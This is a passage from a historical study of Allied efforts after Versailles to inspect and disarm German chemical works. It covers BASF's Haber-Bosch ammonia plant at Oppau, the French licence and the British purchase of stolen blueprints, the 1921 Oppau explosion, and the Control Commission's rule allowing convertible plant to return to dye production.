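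On paper this restored much of what the Allies had cut from Article 172. An officer could now visit Leuna, which the February inspectors could not reach, and perhaps the drafters thought a separate right to enter chemical plants unnecessary. But his right to information was weaker than under the British redraft, which would have entitled the Allies to full particulars of manufacture. Under Article 208 the Control Commission could demand whatever information it deemed necessary "to ensure the complete execution of the military clauses". The Commission judged what was necessary, but an officer asking about ammonia converters still had to connect his question to one of the clauses, and hence to terms such as war material and special plant.

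The treaty gave the air commission more explicit instructions. Article 210 required it to inspect aeroplane, balloon and motor factories, some of which could serve civilian customers, and works making explosives that aircraft could use. Article 208 contained no similar instruction about chemical works. It required the German government to give the Control Commission the locations of factories producing "arms, munitions and war material". If the government regarded Oppau as a fertiliser works, it had no reason to report it.

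Article 203 gave the commissions control over clauses "for the execution of which a time-limit is prescribed". The surrender of special plant, the closure of unapproved factories and the disclosure of processes all had deadlines, but the ban on making gas had none, because the Allies meant it to be permanent. On a strict reading, the Control Commission had to ensure that Germany gave up its gas plant but had no clear mandate to check that nobody built more. Article 213 allowed the League Council to order investigations for as long as the treaty remained in force, but it created no standing body of inspectors.

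Articles 203 to 210 contained no penalty for a firm that refused to answer. In early 1919, British and French officers could close a factory in their zones if its managers refused to talk. The treaty instead required the German government to supply the information, which it had to get from companies that owned the processes and hoped to profit from them.

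## Ammonia synthesis at Oppau: what BASF withheld and what it sold

Article 172 probably did not oblige Germany to explain how BASF made ammonia, although this was the German process that Allied experts most admired. Norris found little else new in the Rhineland, but he reported that everyone considered the Haber plant "a triumph of engineering ingenuity and skill". French, British and American experts all visited Oppau in 1919. France then bargained for a licence, and the British firm Brunner, Mond and Company bought blueprints that two former BASF employees had stolen. These deals would have made little sense if a chemist could have learned the process by visiting the works.

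### What an outsider needed to know

Nitrogen and hydrogen take up half as much space once they have combined, so high pressure favours ammonia. The reaction gives off heat, so low temperature also favours ammonia, but cold gases combine too slowly to be useful. Haber therefore had to run the reaction hot and use high pressure to offset the lower yield. According to Travis, Haber estimated that a mixture at 600°C and 200 atmospheres would reach about 8 per cent ammonia.

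A short calculation shows how much the pressure mattered. If the gases behave ideally and start as three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, the final proportion of ammonia, x, depends on the pressure, P, as follows:

x / (1 − x)² = cP

The constant c depends only on temperature. Haber's estimate puts it at about 0.00047 per atmosphere at 600°C, so at ordinary pressure the mixture would contain only about 0.05 per cent ammonia. Allied chemists could also do this calculation, but they lacked a factory that could run day and night at the high pressures required. For that, they had to understand BASF's catalyst, converters, gas supply and compressors.

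Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that the roughly 100 grams BASF bought were probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch had to find a cheaper catalyst. A colleague designed a test apparatus that took about two grams of catalyst at a time, and BASF built 24 of them. After more than 2,000 trials, Mittasch settled on iron with a promoter, an added substance that does little by itself but makes the iron a much better catalyst.

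A visitor who obtained a piece of this catalyst could have it analysed, but he would not learn from the analysis which minor ingredients mattered or how BASF had prepared the material. Brunner, Mond's laboratory at Northwich analysed Haber-process catalysts that arrived from Germany between February and August 1919, and was still examining catalysts from Oppau in May 1920.

The converter, the vessel in which the gases combined, posed a metallurgical problem. Bosch's first steel tubes burst, and his staff initially blamed the nitrogen. Bosch, who had studied metallurgy before he turned to chemistry, found that hot hydrogen under pressure was entering the steel and removing its carbon, which made it brittle. Early in 1911 he gave the converter two walls. The inner wall was soft iron, which had almost no carbon to lose. Hydrogen seeped through it, losing its pressure on the way, then ran along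 narrow grooves to small holes in the outer wall and escaped before it could damage the steel. From outside, a visitor would have seen a steel cylinder about eight metres long with holes drilled in it, and might well have wondered what the holes were for.

BASF also had to make its own hydrogen and nitrogen. Later in the war it obtained both from gases made by passing air and steam over hot coke. These gases contained a lot of carbon monoxide, which stops an iron catalyst from working. BASF converted most of it with more steam (CO + H₂O → CO₂ + H₂) and then washed the gases to remove the remaining impurities. An inspector could count the washing towers, but he also needed to know what liquid ran through them and how clean the gas had to be when it left.

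The compressors were the most conspicuous part of the plant. A ton of ammonia requires a ton of fresh gas, which occupies about 2,600 cubic metres at ordinary pressure. At its wartime peak of 250 tons a day, Oppau had to compress some 660,000 cubic metres of gas daily. If the gas leaving the converters contained 8 per cent ammonia, nearly seven tons of gas had to pass through them for each ton of product, and pumps had to recirculate almost six of those tons. BASF needed massive compressors of a type no industry had used before. They were probably also the easiest part to copy, since a good engineering firm could design a compressor once it knew the required pressure and volume.

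A visitor to a stopped plant could have measured the pipes and vessels, but he could not have learned how hot the catalyst ran, how fast the gas flowed or how the operators brought a cold converter up to working pressure without wrecking it. He could have read some of this from the gauges on a running plant, but would have needed help from the people who worked there to learn the rest. The president of the British Nitrogen and Carbide Company thought the process was unlikely to spread much beyond Germany, because the costly, complicated plant required great technical skill. His view was reasonable in 1919, although he presumably had a rival product to sell and the process did later spread.

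### How BASF received its visitors

The British Ministry of Munitions sent a commission to Oppau and other chemical works, and received its report in February 1919. The Americans came in the middle of that month, when French chemists were already stationed in the works.

Norris describes a polite reception. Dr Gaus, who was in charge of the Haber plant, showed the visitors its research laboratory, which had tiled walls, hardwood fittings and expensive furniture. He told them the laboratory had cost $2.5 million, and he seemed prouder of it than of the plant. The tour showed how seriously BASF took research, but visitors could see the laboratory without learning what was in the catalyst.

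According to other, less friendly stories about the Oppau visits, BASF stopped the plant while the experts were there, removed ladders so that they could not climb to the equipment, and covered the gauges. Norris mentions none of this, but the omission is weak evidence against the stories, because he was studying gases and left the ammonia plant to the Ordnance officers, whose report he hoped would be published.

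A minister's failure to mention missing ladders or covered gauges six years later is slightly stronger evidence against those stories. In April 1925 a Treasury minister told the House of Commons that the information from Oppau was "practically valueless", according to Hansard (1925). He was under attack for how the government had disposed of the information, and such a story would have helped him. All three stories are plausible, but none can count as documented without a named witness. A halted plant would not prove concealment anyway, because the occupation had sharply cut production at Leverkusen.

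The promise made at Leverkusen to protect trade secrets probably applied at Oppau too, since Norris says that the French ran their inspections in much the same way. It would have covered the composition of the ammonia catalyst and the design of the converter. Norris does not record whether anyone at Oppau refused to answer a question about ammonia. He says that his party learned no secrets of great commercial value, and that it would have learned more with more time.

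### Was fertiliser a war product?

The protection depended on BASF's claim that ammonia was a civilian product. The Allies had not accepted this in February, when they assigned the Haber plant to officers responsible for explosives. Bosch made BASF's case at the peace conference, which he attended as an expert for the German delegation. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* reports that he argued the plants must stay open because the threat of famine was boundless.

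It was a strong argument, given Oppau's origins and the wartime shortage of fertiliser. BASF's history page, *Carl Bosch (1874–1940)*, goes further. It states that the company had always intended to sell nitrate fertilisers as well as ammonium sulphate, and that soon after the works opened Bosch therefore ordered a search for a way to turn ammonia into nitric acid. On this account, even the acid process began as a civilian project. BASF has an obvious interest in this version, but Travis also dates the research to before the war.

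The fertiliser argument was weaker for the equipment that concentrated the acid, because fertiliser makers did not need concentrated acid. BASF could reply that it also used strong acid to make dyes, though in much smaller quantities than it had produced during the war. An inspector who wanted to reduce Germany's capacity for making explosives without harming its food supply would have done better to focus on the concentration plant than on the converters. The French government threatened the converters, and BASF had a great deal to lose, since ammonia, nitric acid and saltpetre brought in nearly half of its revenue by the end of the war.

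### The French licence

During the Versailles negotiations the French delegation threatened to classify the ammonia plants at Oppau and Leuna as armaments factories, which could have closed both under Article 168. Bosch negotiated with the French in person, and according to BASF they reached a compromise in November 1919. BASF could keep making ammonia at both works, and in return it gave the French government a licence for the Haber-Bosch process. The treaty did not come into force until January 1920, so France made the agreement before it could use Article 168.

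*“Productive Collateral” or “Economic Sense?”* outlines the terms of the agreement that underlay the state nitrogen enterprise, the Office National Industriel de l'Azote. BASF would transfer its technology in exchange for a share of the profits and an arrangement about markets. France made a similar agreement over dyes with BASF and its partners at the end of 1920, but withdrew from it unilaterally in 1924.

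Contemporary reports differ about the date of the ammonia agreement. In March 1924 a British MP called it "recently concluded" (Hansard 1924). But Papers Past's *Ruhr Occupation*, a newspaper cable of May 1923, dates the French right to use the process to 1919, as BASF does. The MP may have meant a later step in carrying out the agreement, because France was slow to use the process. When French troops seized BASF's works in 1923, the French government was still converting its powder factory at Toulouse to make nitrates from the air. Another MP suggested in 1924 that the French were already producing 120,000 tons of nitrates a year this way. The minister would not comment. The figure is hard to believe of a factory that was still being converted ten months earlier, and may have been a target.

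According to the newspaper cable, the French right came from Article 297 of the treaty, which dealt with German private property and rights in Allied countries. The article gave France a claim on German patents without BASF's consent. The French at first regarded the patents as a windfall, but found them difficult to exploit without a partnership between French and German chemists. The patents described the invention, but using it also required people who had run a converter.

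France had better access to BASF than any other power. BASF was on the left bank of the Rhine, where French forces stayed until 1930, while Bayer and Hoechst were on the right bank, where the French held territory only for short periods. French chemists had been watching Oppau daily since early 1919, yet by November their government was willing to give up the threat of closure in return for BASF's cooperation. This is better evidence of the limits of inspection than the failure of British and American inspectors to learn more on short visits. France may also have wanted to avoid legal trouble or save time, but a wish to save time would itself suggest that its chemists could not quickly build a plant from what they had seen.

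*The new chemistry of nitrogen during the inter-war years* (2014) recounts that engineers in several Allied countries returned to Haber's basic reaction during the war and tried to run it under different conditions. One result was the French engineer Georges Claude's process, which used far higher pressures. The Société de la Grande Paroisse, founded in 1919, brought it into operation. By the simple formula given earlier, raising the pressure from 200 to 1,000 atmospheres at 600°C would increase the proportion of ammonia from 8 per cent to about 26 per cent. A plant would then have much less gas to recirculate, but it would need considerably stronger vessels. Claude's success meant that BASF did not have the only process for making synthetic ammonia, though it had the only one that had been tested on a large scale.

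The licence did nothing to disarm Germany. BASF kept both works and the people who ran them, and France gave up its best pretext for closing the plants. France would now acquire a nitrogen industry as well. The French government evidently did not distinguish sharply between fertiliser and munitions either, since it chose a powder factory as the site for its new plant.

### The British report and the stolen blueprints

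Britain had planned an ammonia works before anyone could visit Oppau. In March 1918 the Minister of Munitions received permission to build a factory at Billingham-on-Tees that would eventually make 60,000 tons of ammonium nitrate a year. Labour and materials were scarce, and little of it had been built by the Armistice. In October 1919 the Cabinet considered a recommendation to sell the site while safeguarding the government's interest in nitric acid for explosives, and agreed to advertise the site. Britain was thus trying to secure the same kind of war potential that worried it in Germany.

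Brunner, Mond was the only suitable applicant. The contract of 22 April 1920 gave it the land, some roads and foundations, and a promise of all the government's information on processes, including the Oppau report. By then the state had committed about £1 million to the project. The government refused to disclose the price.

Five years later the Labour MP John Beckett began asking about the sale. On 10 March 1925 (Hansard, 1925), he asked whether a Lieutenant-Colonel Pollitt, a member of the Oppau commission, was now a director of the Brunner, Mond subsidiary that ran the ammonia business. The War Secretary, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, said he had not the slightest idea. In a debate on 1 April (Hansard, 1925), Beckett claimed that members of the commission had resigned their posts on returning from Germany and gone to work for the purchaser. He complained that the government had thrown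 in the Haber process with the factory "like a pound of tea".

Beckett offered to withdraw the charge if it was wrong, but ministers never settled the matter. Walter Guinness of the Treasury refused to name the members, even after Beckett pointed out that some of them were writing to the newspapers about it (Hansard, 1925). Beckett may well have been right about Pollitt's employment, since a G. P. Pollitt was exchanging confidential letters with one of Brunner, Mond's engineers by August 1920. But that does not show that any official acted improperly, because a firm trying to build an ammonia works would naturally want to hire people who had seen one.

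Ministers contradicted each other about whether the report was useful. In Hansard's *Nitrogen fixation*, Worthington-Evans said that the purchasers of the factory "made use of the information". On 7 April Guinness told the House that it was practically valueless and that nobody in Britain was using it. Neither man was an ideal witness, because they were speaking years after the event and the War Office could not give a consistent answer on whether it had a copy of the report. Guinness also had a reason to play down the report's value, because he was defending a sale whose price Beckett considered too low.

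He undermined his own case in his written answer, where he explained that information obtained since the Armistice, particularly from chemical works in occupied Germany, had shown that the original plan for Billingham would need a great deal of modification. The visits therefore seem to have saved the government from building the wrong factory, even if the report was no guide to building a better one.

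In his answer, Guinness also cited Article 172, claiming that it required Germany to disclose how it made "all such chemicals as are here in question". This was a broad reading of the article. Even on that reading, the article could not have authorized the visit, because the ministry had received the commission's report four months before Germany signed the treaty.

Brunner, Mond evidently needed more than the report. Early in 1920, about a year after the commission's visit, it was considering bringing three American companies into a consortium to develop the process. Then it obtained the stolen blueprints. Lothar Meinzer's *“Productive Collateral” or “Economic Sense?”* follows W. J. Reader's history of Imperial Chemical Industries, which Brunner, Mond later helped form, in saying that the Haber-Bosch technology became usable in Britain only after two former BASF employees had sold the plans.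 Drawings could supply details that an inspector would have struggled to measure, such as the thickness of the converter's two walls and the spacing of its holes. They would have been less help with making the catalyst, but Brunner, Mond had been analysing samples of that for some time.

In March 1924 the War Secretary, Stephen Walsh, assured the House that Britain had taken "similar steps" to France with a British firm. France had a contract with BASF and could ask the company for help, whereas Brunner, Mond had to work out the difficulties for itself. By May 1925 Brunner, Mond's ammonia subsidiary had received £2 million of credit under a government scheme, according to Hansard (1925).

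### Did the inspections help?

The Americans probably gained least from Oppau. They had no licence and had spent less than two days at BASF. They had some experience of their own, since the General Chemical Company had developed a version of the synthesis, and by August 1919 engineers were studying heat transfer in a plant at Sheffield, Alabama. But Meinzer dates American use of the Haber-Bosch technology later than British use, which suggests that neither the Sheffield plant nor the visit to Oppau had been enough. By then other processes were becoming available. Travis's *First Steps* explains that the synthetic ammonia industry spread around the world after the war using the processes of Brunner Mond, Claude and the Italian Luigi Casale.

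Meinzer makes two judgements that seem to conflict. He says that the British and Americans investigated the ammonia plants thoroughly, "evidently with no tangible success". Elsewhere he says that one can only speculate about how well the espionage as a whole succeeded, but that the factory inspections and the patent applications the Allies had impounded during the war were at least "no hindrance".

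The two remarks can both be true. The first concerns working ammonia plants, and Meinzer seems to be right about those, since no power is known to have built one from its inspectors' notes alone. The second sets a much lower standard, and the changes to the Billingham plan suggest that the inspections met it comfortably. An engineer who had seen Oppau would have understood a stolen drawing more quickly than one who had not. It is impossible to say how much more quickly, because Brunner, Mond had the report, the catalyst samples and the blueprints, and nobody tried to build the same works with only one of them.

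The visits did no more for disarmament than the French licence did. A perfect report on the catalyst might have served the reasonable aim of making Britain less dependent on Chilean nitrate in another war, but it would have left Oppau as ready for military production as before.

### The explosion of September 1921

On the morning of 21 September 1921, an explosion at Oppau killed more than 500 people and left a crater 165 metres long. The works had supplied the German army only three years earlier, so it was natural to suspect that BASF had been secretly making explosives or experimenting with weapons there.

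The known facts point to fertiliser as the cause of the Oppau explosion. According to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*, the silo contained about 4,500 tonnes of ammonium sulphate nitrate, which set as hard as rock in storage. Workers had loosened it with small explosive charges more than 20,000 times without an accident, and BASF's tests had seemed to show that a mixture of equal parts ammonium sulphate and ammonium nitrate could not explode. Early in 1921, however, the firm began spraying the hot liquid fertiliser into the silo instead of cooling it in a screw apparatus.

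Both the Bavarian parliament and the Reichstag set up inquiries into the explosion. The Reichstag committee concluded that nobody could reliably determine the cause. This uncertainty and the nature of the subject left room for rumour. Haller, in *Das Explosionsunglück in der BASF vom 21. September 1921*, quotes the historian Joachim Radkau's view that the causes could be explained only hypothetically and that research into them remained largely confined to small circles of experts. Those experts were trying to explain why a supposedly safe fertiliser had exploded, not whether BASF was hiding a weapons plant.

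BASF and the German parliaments had a stake in their own findings, so an Allied officer had some reason to be cautious about them. But he could also check them independently, because French forces were occupying the area when the silo blew up and sent medical staff and police to help. If there had been a secret munitions plant, the French would have had to miss it both before and after the disaster.

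BASF had the makings of explosives even without a secret plant. Half of the silo's contents, about 2,250 tonnes, was ammonium nitrate, which the German army had used during the war to stretch its supply of TNT. The nitrate was of little use for filling shells once BASF had combined it with ammonium sulphate, but the works could have sent it to a shell-filling factory before that step.

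## The Control Commission in the chemical factories, 1920–1922

On 27 April 1920 Viscount Curzon asked in the House of Commons whether Germany had apparatus for making and using poison gas, "either immediately or at short notice". Churchill replied that he could not say until the Control Commission had finished inspecting the factories (Hansard, 1920). He could have given at least a partial answer, since Allied chemists had found Bayer's wartime phosgene plant intact fourteen months earlier. But those chemists had seen only the occupied Rhineland, whereas the Commission could enter chemical works anywhere in Germany. Its officers now had to decide what each firm could keep.

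The Allies had expected the inspections to be brief. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, note that under the treaty the inspectors should have finished by 31 March 1920 and left later supervision to the League of Nations. According to Tanner, the German government asked for trial inspections as early as September 1919 because it hoped to limit the whole process to three months. The treaty was not ratified until January 1920. For most of 1919, Allied officers had no inspection organization in unoccupied Germany, and they could not check German claims to have destroyed large amounts of war material during that time.

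### Officers and votes

General Nollet of France headed the Commission from Berlin. It had separate sub-commissions for troops, fortifications and armaments. Major-General Sir Francis Bingham of Britain led the armaments sub-commission, which dealt with munitions factories as well as weapons.

France had four of the Commission's nine votes, Britain two, and Belgium, Italy and Japan one each. French officers also took the places meant for Americans, because the US Senate had refused to ratify the treaty. The Commission decided by majority until 1923, when the Conference of Ambassadors made it act unanimously. Belgium tended to agree with France, so for the first three years the two countries could outvote the others. British leniency alone therefore cannot explain why the Commission spared a good deal of chemical plant in that period.

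Nollet put his staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. Tanner counts 291 officers, 88 interpreters and 654 "inspectors", most of whom were probably Nollet's enlisted men. The Commission's staff made 33,381 inspections in 39½ months, or about 28 a day. Even if all 337 officers had gone out every day, each inspection would have averaged only about twelve officer-days. By comparison, at least 25 chemists spent ten days on the works around Cologne in February 1919.

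The average includes barracks and forts, and a large dye works presumably took longer to inspect than a barracks. But the Commission could not have questioned every German chemical firm as thoroughly as Hartley's party had questioned Bayer. Its officers were also mostly soldiers, whereas the 1919 visitors had studied the same reactions at home and had therefore caught false statements.

### From declaration to destruction

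In principle, each inspection began with the German government declaring where factories made arms, munitions and war material, and the Commission's officers then went to check. The officers could also visit undeclared works, so staying off the list gave a firm no legal protection, but someone first had to suspect that the works was worth visiting.

The armaments officers paid informers to help with this. An informer could receive up to 2.5 per cent of the value of what the officers found, capped at 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had advanced for allowances. Tanner repeats the Commission's claim to have received 20 million denunciations, which cannot be right because it would mean roughly one for every three people in Germany.

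The Commission paid informants only when its officers found material. This suited hidden weapons, such as the 600 gun barrels that inspectors discovered at one plant in Saxony. It was much less useful in a dye works, where the important vessels stood in plain view. A chemist who knew of an unreported process for making gas could earn nothing by revealing it.

Allied officers arranged visits through a German liaison organisation known as the Peace Commission, which provided an officer to accompany them. Some liaison officers said they needed higher authority to answer a question, or asked to postpone the visit because a crowd might molest the visitors. At other times the liaison officer failed to appear, which gave the site manager an excuse to refuse entry. The Naval Control Commission, which inspected factories under the same system, complained in the spring of 1920 that liaison officers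 created "obstacles and unpleasantness at every turn".

Nobody could move a nitrating house overnight, so in that respect a few days' delay mattered less at a chemical works than at a rifle store. But a firm could easily remove papers and samples, as the missing production books on the Rhine had shown.

Once inside a plant, the officer had to decide what counted as "war material", a term the Conference of Ambassadors left the Commission to define. General Morgan, the British representative on the sub-commission for troops, asked, "How are you to distinguish between war explosives and commercial explosives?" Identifying the chemical did not always settle the question. Picric acid, for instance, was used to dye silk yellow long before armies filled shells with it. Bingham had a similar problem with sporting and military rifles. He recalled that his officers had given a ruling, though the machinery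 for making the two was "practically the same".

The Commission then sent its decision to the German authorities, who had to provide the workmen and pay for any demolition while Allied officers watched. Burns and Urquidi argue that "control" was therefore a misleading name, and that the French *contrôle*, meaning inspection or auditing, described the work better. If the Germans refused an order, Nollet could not enforce it himself and had to appeal to higher Allied bodies: Marshal Foch's military committee at Versailles, the Conference of Ambassadors and, for major decisions, the heads of the Allied governments. The German government also tried to bypass him by dealing directly with the Conference, until the Allies stopped the practice in 1922.

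The Commission wanted to keep officers at some works after the first visit. The Germans objected that the right to visit "as often as" the Allies wished did not allow officers to live in private factories. Foch overruled them, and eight control officers settled in Essen to watch the main arms works there. This known case concerns guns, but permanent observers would have been at least as useful in a chemical works. An officer who stayed for a month could follow phosgene cylinders to the dye shed and check whether the gas was going into dyes, which he could not tell from seeing it made on a single visit.

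### The rule on convertible plant

On 10 November 1921 an MP named Woolcock asked whether the Commission had allowed German firms to convert special plant to other uses, although the treaty required its destruction. He also asked what qualified a military body to make "such a departure from the Treaty". In reply, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, the War Secretary, summarised Allied policy (Hansard, 1921). He said that, apart from what the German army and police were allowed, all special plant had been or was being "destroyed or rendered useless for the manufacture of war material". Firms were reconverting certain plant "capable of peace production" under the Commission's supervision. He denied any departure from the treaty and did not answer the question about qualifications.

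The denial depended on the words "for the manufacture of war material". Article 169 said only that Germany must surrender special plant "to be destroyed or rendered useless". A vessel that has gone back to making dyes is not making TNT, but it is far from useless. Worthington-Evans had in effect replaced a requirement about the equipment's condition with one about its current use. The article also required surrender, whereas a firm that converted its plant kept it.

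Woolcock was probably right about the wording, at least for equipment that counted as special plant. The government could have replied that a vessel built for dyes had never been "intended" for military material, even if it had been used to make explosives for three years. Worthington-Evans's word "reconverting" fits that argument, since it implies a return to an earlier use. But the argument would not have covered plant that a firm had built during the war and only later found a civilian use for, and his phrase "capable of peace production" seems to include that plant as well.

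There was also a practical case for conversion, apart from the dyes that the Allies wanted as reparations. Tanner notes that the Commission's closures were already adding to unemployment while the army was discharging several hundred thousand men. British dye makers, however, stood to gain from a strict reading of Article 169, which would have removed some of their competitors' equipment.

The Allies had already accepted conversion for other kinds of material. In January 1921 they gave the Naval Control Commission full authority to return items to Germany that could be "really used for commercial purposes", according to the Office of the Historian. By the end of 1922, the Reparation Commission's sales of converted war material from land disarmament had brought in about 45 million gold marks. Germany got reparation credit for non-military material, but not for what the Allies took into their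 own forces unless they later sold it or put it to civil use. German officials therefore had a financial as well as an industrial reason to argue that an item was civilian.

These sales are an imperfect precedent for the chemical works, because buyers removed surrendered lathes from the arms factories, whereas Bayer's reconverted vessels stayed at Leverkusen with the chemists who had used them for war. The Conference of Ambassadors came closer to settling Woolcock's legal objection on 1 June 1922, when it confirmed all the Commission's earlier decisions on classifying German material and made further concessions on tools, vehicles and railway equipment. If those decisions included the conversions, the governments that had written the treaty had now approved them, though this approval did not make the conversions any harder to reverse.

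The changes needed to convert a plant varied from firm to firm. M. Philips Price (1921), a British journalist writing from Germany, described the Commission's first orders to the Deutsche Werke, a state-owned group of former arms factories. The Commission inspected the works in 1920 and demanded changes to the machinery, which mostly did not seriously interfere with the move to peacetime production. Price admired the power of the workers' council there and wanted the enterprise to succeed, but Bingham also gave an example of large-scale conversion. Krupp, whose Essen works had produced a gun every hour late in the war, was making sewing machines and farm machinery by 1924. Bingham's officers had destroyed 5,500 tons of Krupp's machinery.

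Conversion meant a real loss of capacity for Krupp, which could not have gone back to making guns at the old rate without replacing those machines. In the dye industry it meant little more than a change of product. The same kind of vessel could be used for dyes and war chemicals, so a firm that went back to making dyes might have had to replace very little.

Historians have judged the chemical inspections harshly. Johnson and MacLeod (2006) called their study of them *The War the Victors Lost*. A description of *Frontline and Factory*, the book in which the study appeared, calls the inspections the world's first attempt to monitor "dual-use" chemical technologies, and an "ultimately unsuccessful" one. The convertible-plant rule helps explain this result, because once the Allies adopted it, the Commission could carry out its orders perfectly and still leave most of the dye industry's war potential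 in place.

### Bayer under the rule

Bayer's Leverkusen works had almost every kind of plant the rule covered. Bayer dismantled its purpose-built explosives plants under Allied supervision and went on making dyes. The table applies the rule, as Worthington-Evans stated it, to these and other parts of the works. The dismantling of the explosives plants is the only recorded outcome for wartime equipment, and the rest of the third column shows what the rule implied.

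| Plant at Leverkusen | Peacetime use | Treatment under the rule | What a return to war production would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built explosives plants | None | Destruction | New plant |
| Dye plant that Bayer had turned over to TNT | Dyes | Reconversion | About six weeks for each unit, as in the war |
| Mustard gas vessels | Many ordinary chemical operations | Reuse of the vessels, removal of the special cubicles | New ventilated cubicles and a supply of thiodiglycol |
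| Phosgene plant | Dye making | Continued operation | Shells or cylinders to fill |

Demolishing the explosives plants was worthwhile. Without these purpose-built plants, Germany would have needed at least 48 converted dye units, each making 250 tons of TNT a month, to meet the army's wartime demand for explosives. Even if the dye firms had found that many suitable vessels and enough nitric acid, Germany could not have returned to full production in six weeks.

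The rule was least effective against gas, because much smaller tonnages mattered and the firms needed fewer special buildings. For mustard gas, Leverkusen was probably the wrong place to inspect, because Bayer had relied on BASF for thiodiglycol. The Commission could have hindered production more by monitoring this intermediate than by arguing over standard vessels, but it would have needed a chemist to point this out and authority over a product that was not itself a gas.

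The Commission could order almost nothing to be done about phosgene, because Bayer was already making it for dyes again. The Leverkusen plant could produce only about a tenth of what BASF had averaged during the war, so the danger was modest. However, the same rule would have applied to a much larger plant, as long as the firm could find customers for the dyes.

### Ammonia, nitric acid and chlorine

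France's licence agreement with BASF had largely settled the fate of the ammonia works before the Commission officially began. Burns and Urquidi cite nitrogen compounds as an example of the Commission's difficulty in telling civilian products from military ones. But an officer who decided that ammonia was war material would have been reopening an agreement made by the government of the Commission's French president.

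The evidence on nitric acid is less direct. The Oppau silo held about 2,250 tonnes of ammonium nitrate when it exploded in September 1921. BASF would have needed about 1,770 tonnes of nitric acid to make it, since 63 parts of acid by weight give 80 of ammonium nitrate. At its 1918 rate of 140 tons a day, the firm could have made that much acid in a little under two weeks. BASF was therefore almost certainly still oxidising ammonia to nitric acid in the Commission's second year, which the rule allowed because the product was fertiliser.

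It remains uncertain how much acid-concentration plant the inspectors destroyed. Fertiliser makers could use dilute acid, so the silo shows only that the stages before concentration were working. The dye firms needed strong acid, which was an argument for keeping some concentration plant but not all of their wartime capacity. Hoechst had shut down much of its costly wartime equipment, so some of that capacity disappeared for commercial reasons, whatever the Commission ordered.

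The air inspectors were stricter about hydrogen, one of the ingredients of ammonia. By the end of 1920 the Aeronautical Control Commission was having hydrogen factories demolished, presumably because they had supplied airships. Oppau and Leuna also made enormous quantities of hydrogen, but they continued production. The Allies were evidently willing to destroy a chemical plant when they could connect it with a particular weapon, and hydrogen that went straight into fertiliser had no such connection.

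Chlorine posed the same problem as phosgene because it was both a war gas and a basic material for the dye industry. The Landesarchiv Sachsen-Anhalt, in central Germany, holds a works directorate's file from 1920–1921 entitled *Militärkontrollkommission (Mikoko) Chlor*, so the directors of at least one firm, probably well outside the occupied Rhineland, knew of the Commission's interest in chlorine. A ban on chlorine production would have crippled a large part of civilian chemistry, and under the convertible-plant rule the Commission had no reason to attempt one.

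### What the Commission destroyed

Richard Shuster's history of German disarmament gives a chapter each to the Allied campaigns against war material and war production. Material was much easier to count, because officers could pile up rifles, break them and report a total. The table gives three of the surviving totals. Bingham gave his in a London lecture, which a New Zealand newspaper reported in *Disarming Germany* (1924). The 1922 newspaper count comes from the *New York Times*, as cited by Tanner, and the German count comes from a speech Hitler made as Chancellor in 1935.

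| Item | Tanner (newspaper count, May 1922) | *Disarming Germany* (Bingham, 1924) | Office of the Historian (German figures, 1935) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and carbines | 5,855,000 | 4,500,000 | 6,007,000 |
| Machine guns | 104,000 | 87,000 | 130,558 |
| Artillery ammunition | 35,700,000 loaded shells and mines | 38,000,000 rounds | 38,750,000 projectiles |
| Fuses | not given | 115,000,000 | 60,400,000 |
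| Powder | not given | not given | 37,600 tons |
| Machinery | not given | 5,500 tons at Krupp | 2,500 machines from the war industry |

The totals for artillery ammunition agree fairly well, but some of the other counts differ widely. Bingham's total for rifles is more than a million below one published two and a half years earlier, perhaps because he left out weapons that the Germans had destroyed without Allied officers present. His figure for fuses is nearly double the one Hitler gave on the day he announced the return of conscription. The announcement gave Hitler a motive to make the German sacrifice look large, but that would not explain why his figure for fuses is lower than Bingham's.

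None of these lists separates gas shells from other shells or gives a figure for gas plant or nitrating vessels. The item most closely related to the chemical industry is the powder. The 37,600 tons of it weighed about as much as three months of the army's wartime requirement for explosives, although powder drives a shell out of the gun and high explosive bursts it. Losing that stock would have hampered Germany in the first weeks of a war but would not have reduced the rate at which the factories could make more.

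Bingham's lecture suggests that his officers had grown sceptical of German claims that equipment had peaceful uses. Someone had asked them to spare the army's range-finders because they were good for measuring the height of clouds. The officers had also heard that a flame-thrower could burn insects off trees, and had received a serious request not to blow up certain factories because the noise would stop the local hens from laying. An officer could reject these pleas without technical training, but a dye manager who made a similar plea, saying that he needed his nitrating vessels for dyes, was telling the truth.

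The work was slow. In December 1920 the Italian government wanted to reduce the Commission's staff, but the British War Office thought this unlikely to be possible soon because so much surrendered material still had to be destroyed, according to the War Office's *Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control in Germany* (1920). In August 1921 Foch's committee reported that the designated arms had all been destroyed, but that German firms had delayed their change to commercial production "under various pretexts" and that the chance they might go on making war material remained a "danger".

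Foch and Bingham had already disagreed about the reason for such delays. At the Boulogne conference in June 1920, Foch told Lloyd George that the Germans were deliberately evading the treaty. Bingham had just reported that the government and most of the people wanted to carry out the disarmament clauses quickly, but that disorder in the country was holding them up. He made an exception for some of the military, who seized on any interpretation that favoured them. Strikes and coal shortages did slow demolition that year, at least in the naval work, and a factory owner with no peacetime orders had little reason to hurry. Both explanations could be true, and a firm that wanted to preserve its war plant could use a lack of customers as an excuse for delay.

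### Germany's chemical disclosure

Germany missed the Article 172 deadline of 10 April 1920. On 30 December, Foch's committee still listed the article among the clauses Germany had not carried out, noting in particular the missing information on explosives.

This makes Bingham's report to the Boulogne conference look rather generous. He wrote that he could not identify "any definite violation" of the disarmament clauses apart from some gun-making at Essen, although the deadline for the chemical disclosure had passed two months earlier. Perhaps he had received part of the information, or perhaps a late document seemed trivial to him when he had millions of rifles to destroy.

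On 5 May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands at once, and Germany gave in. By 13 August, Foch's committee could report that Germany had disclosed its information on explosives and chemicals. The threat probably hastened the disclosure, though Germany may have delivered some of the information earlier in the year. The information arrived eight to sixteen months late.

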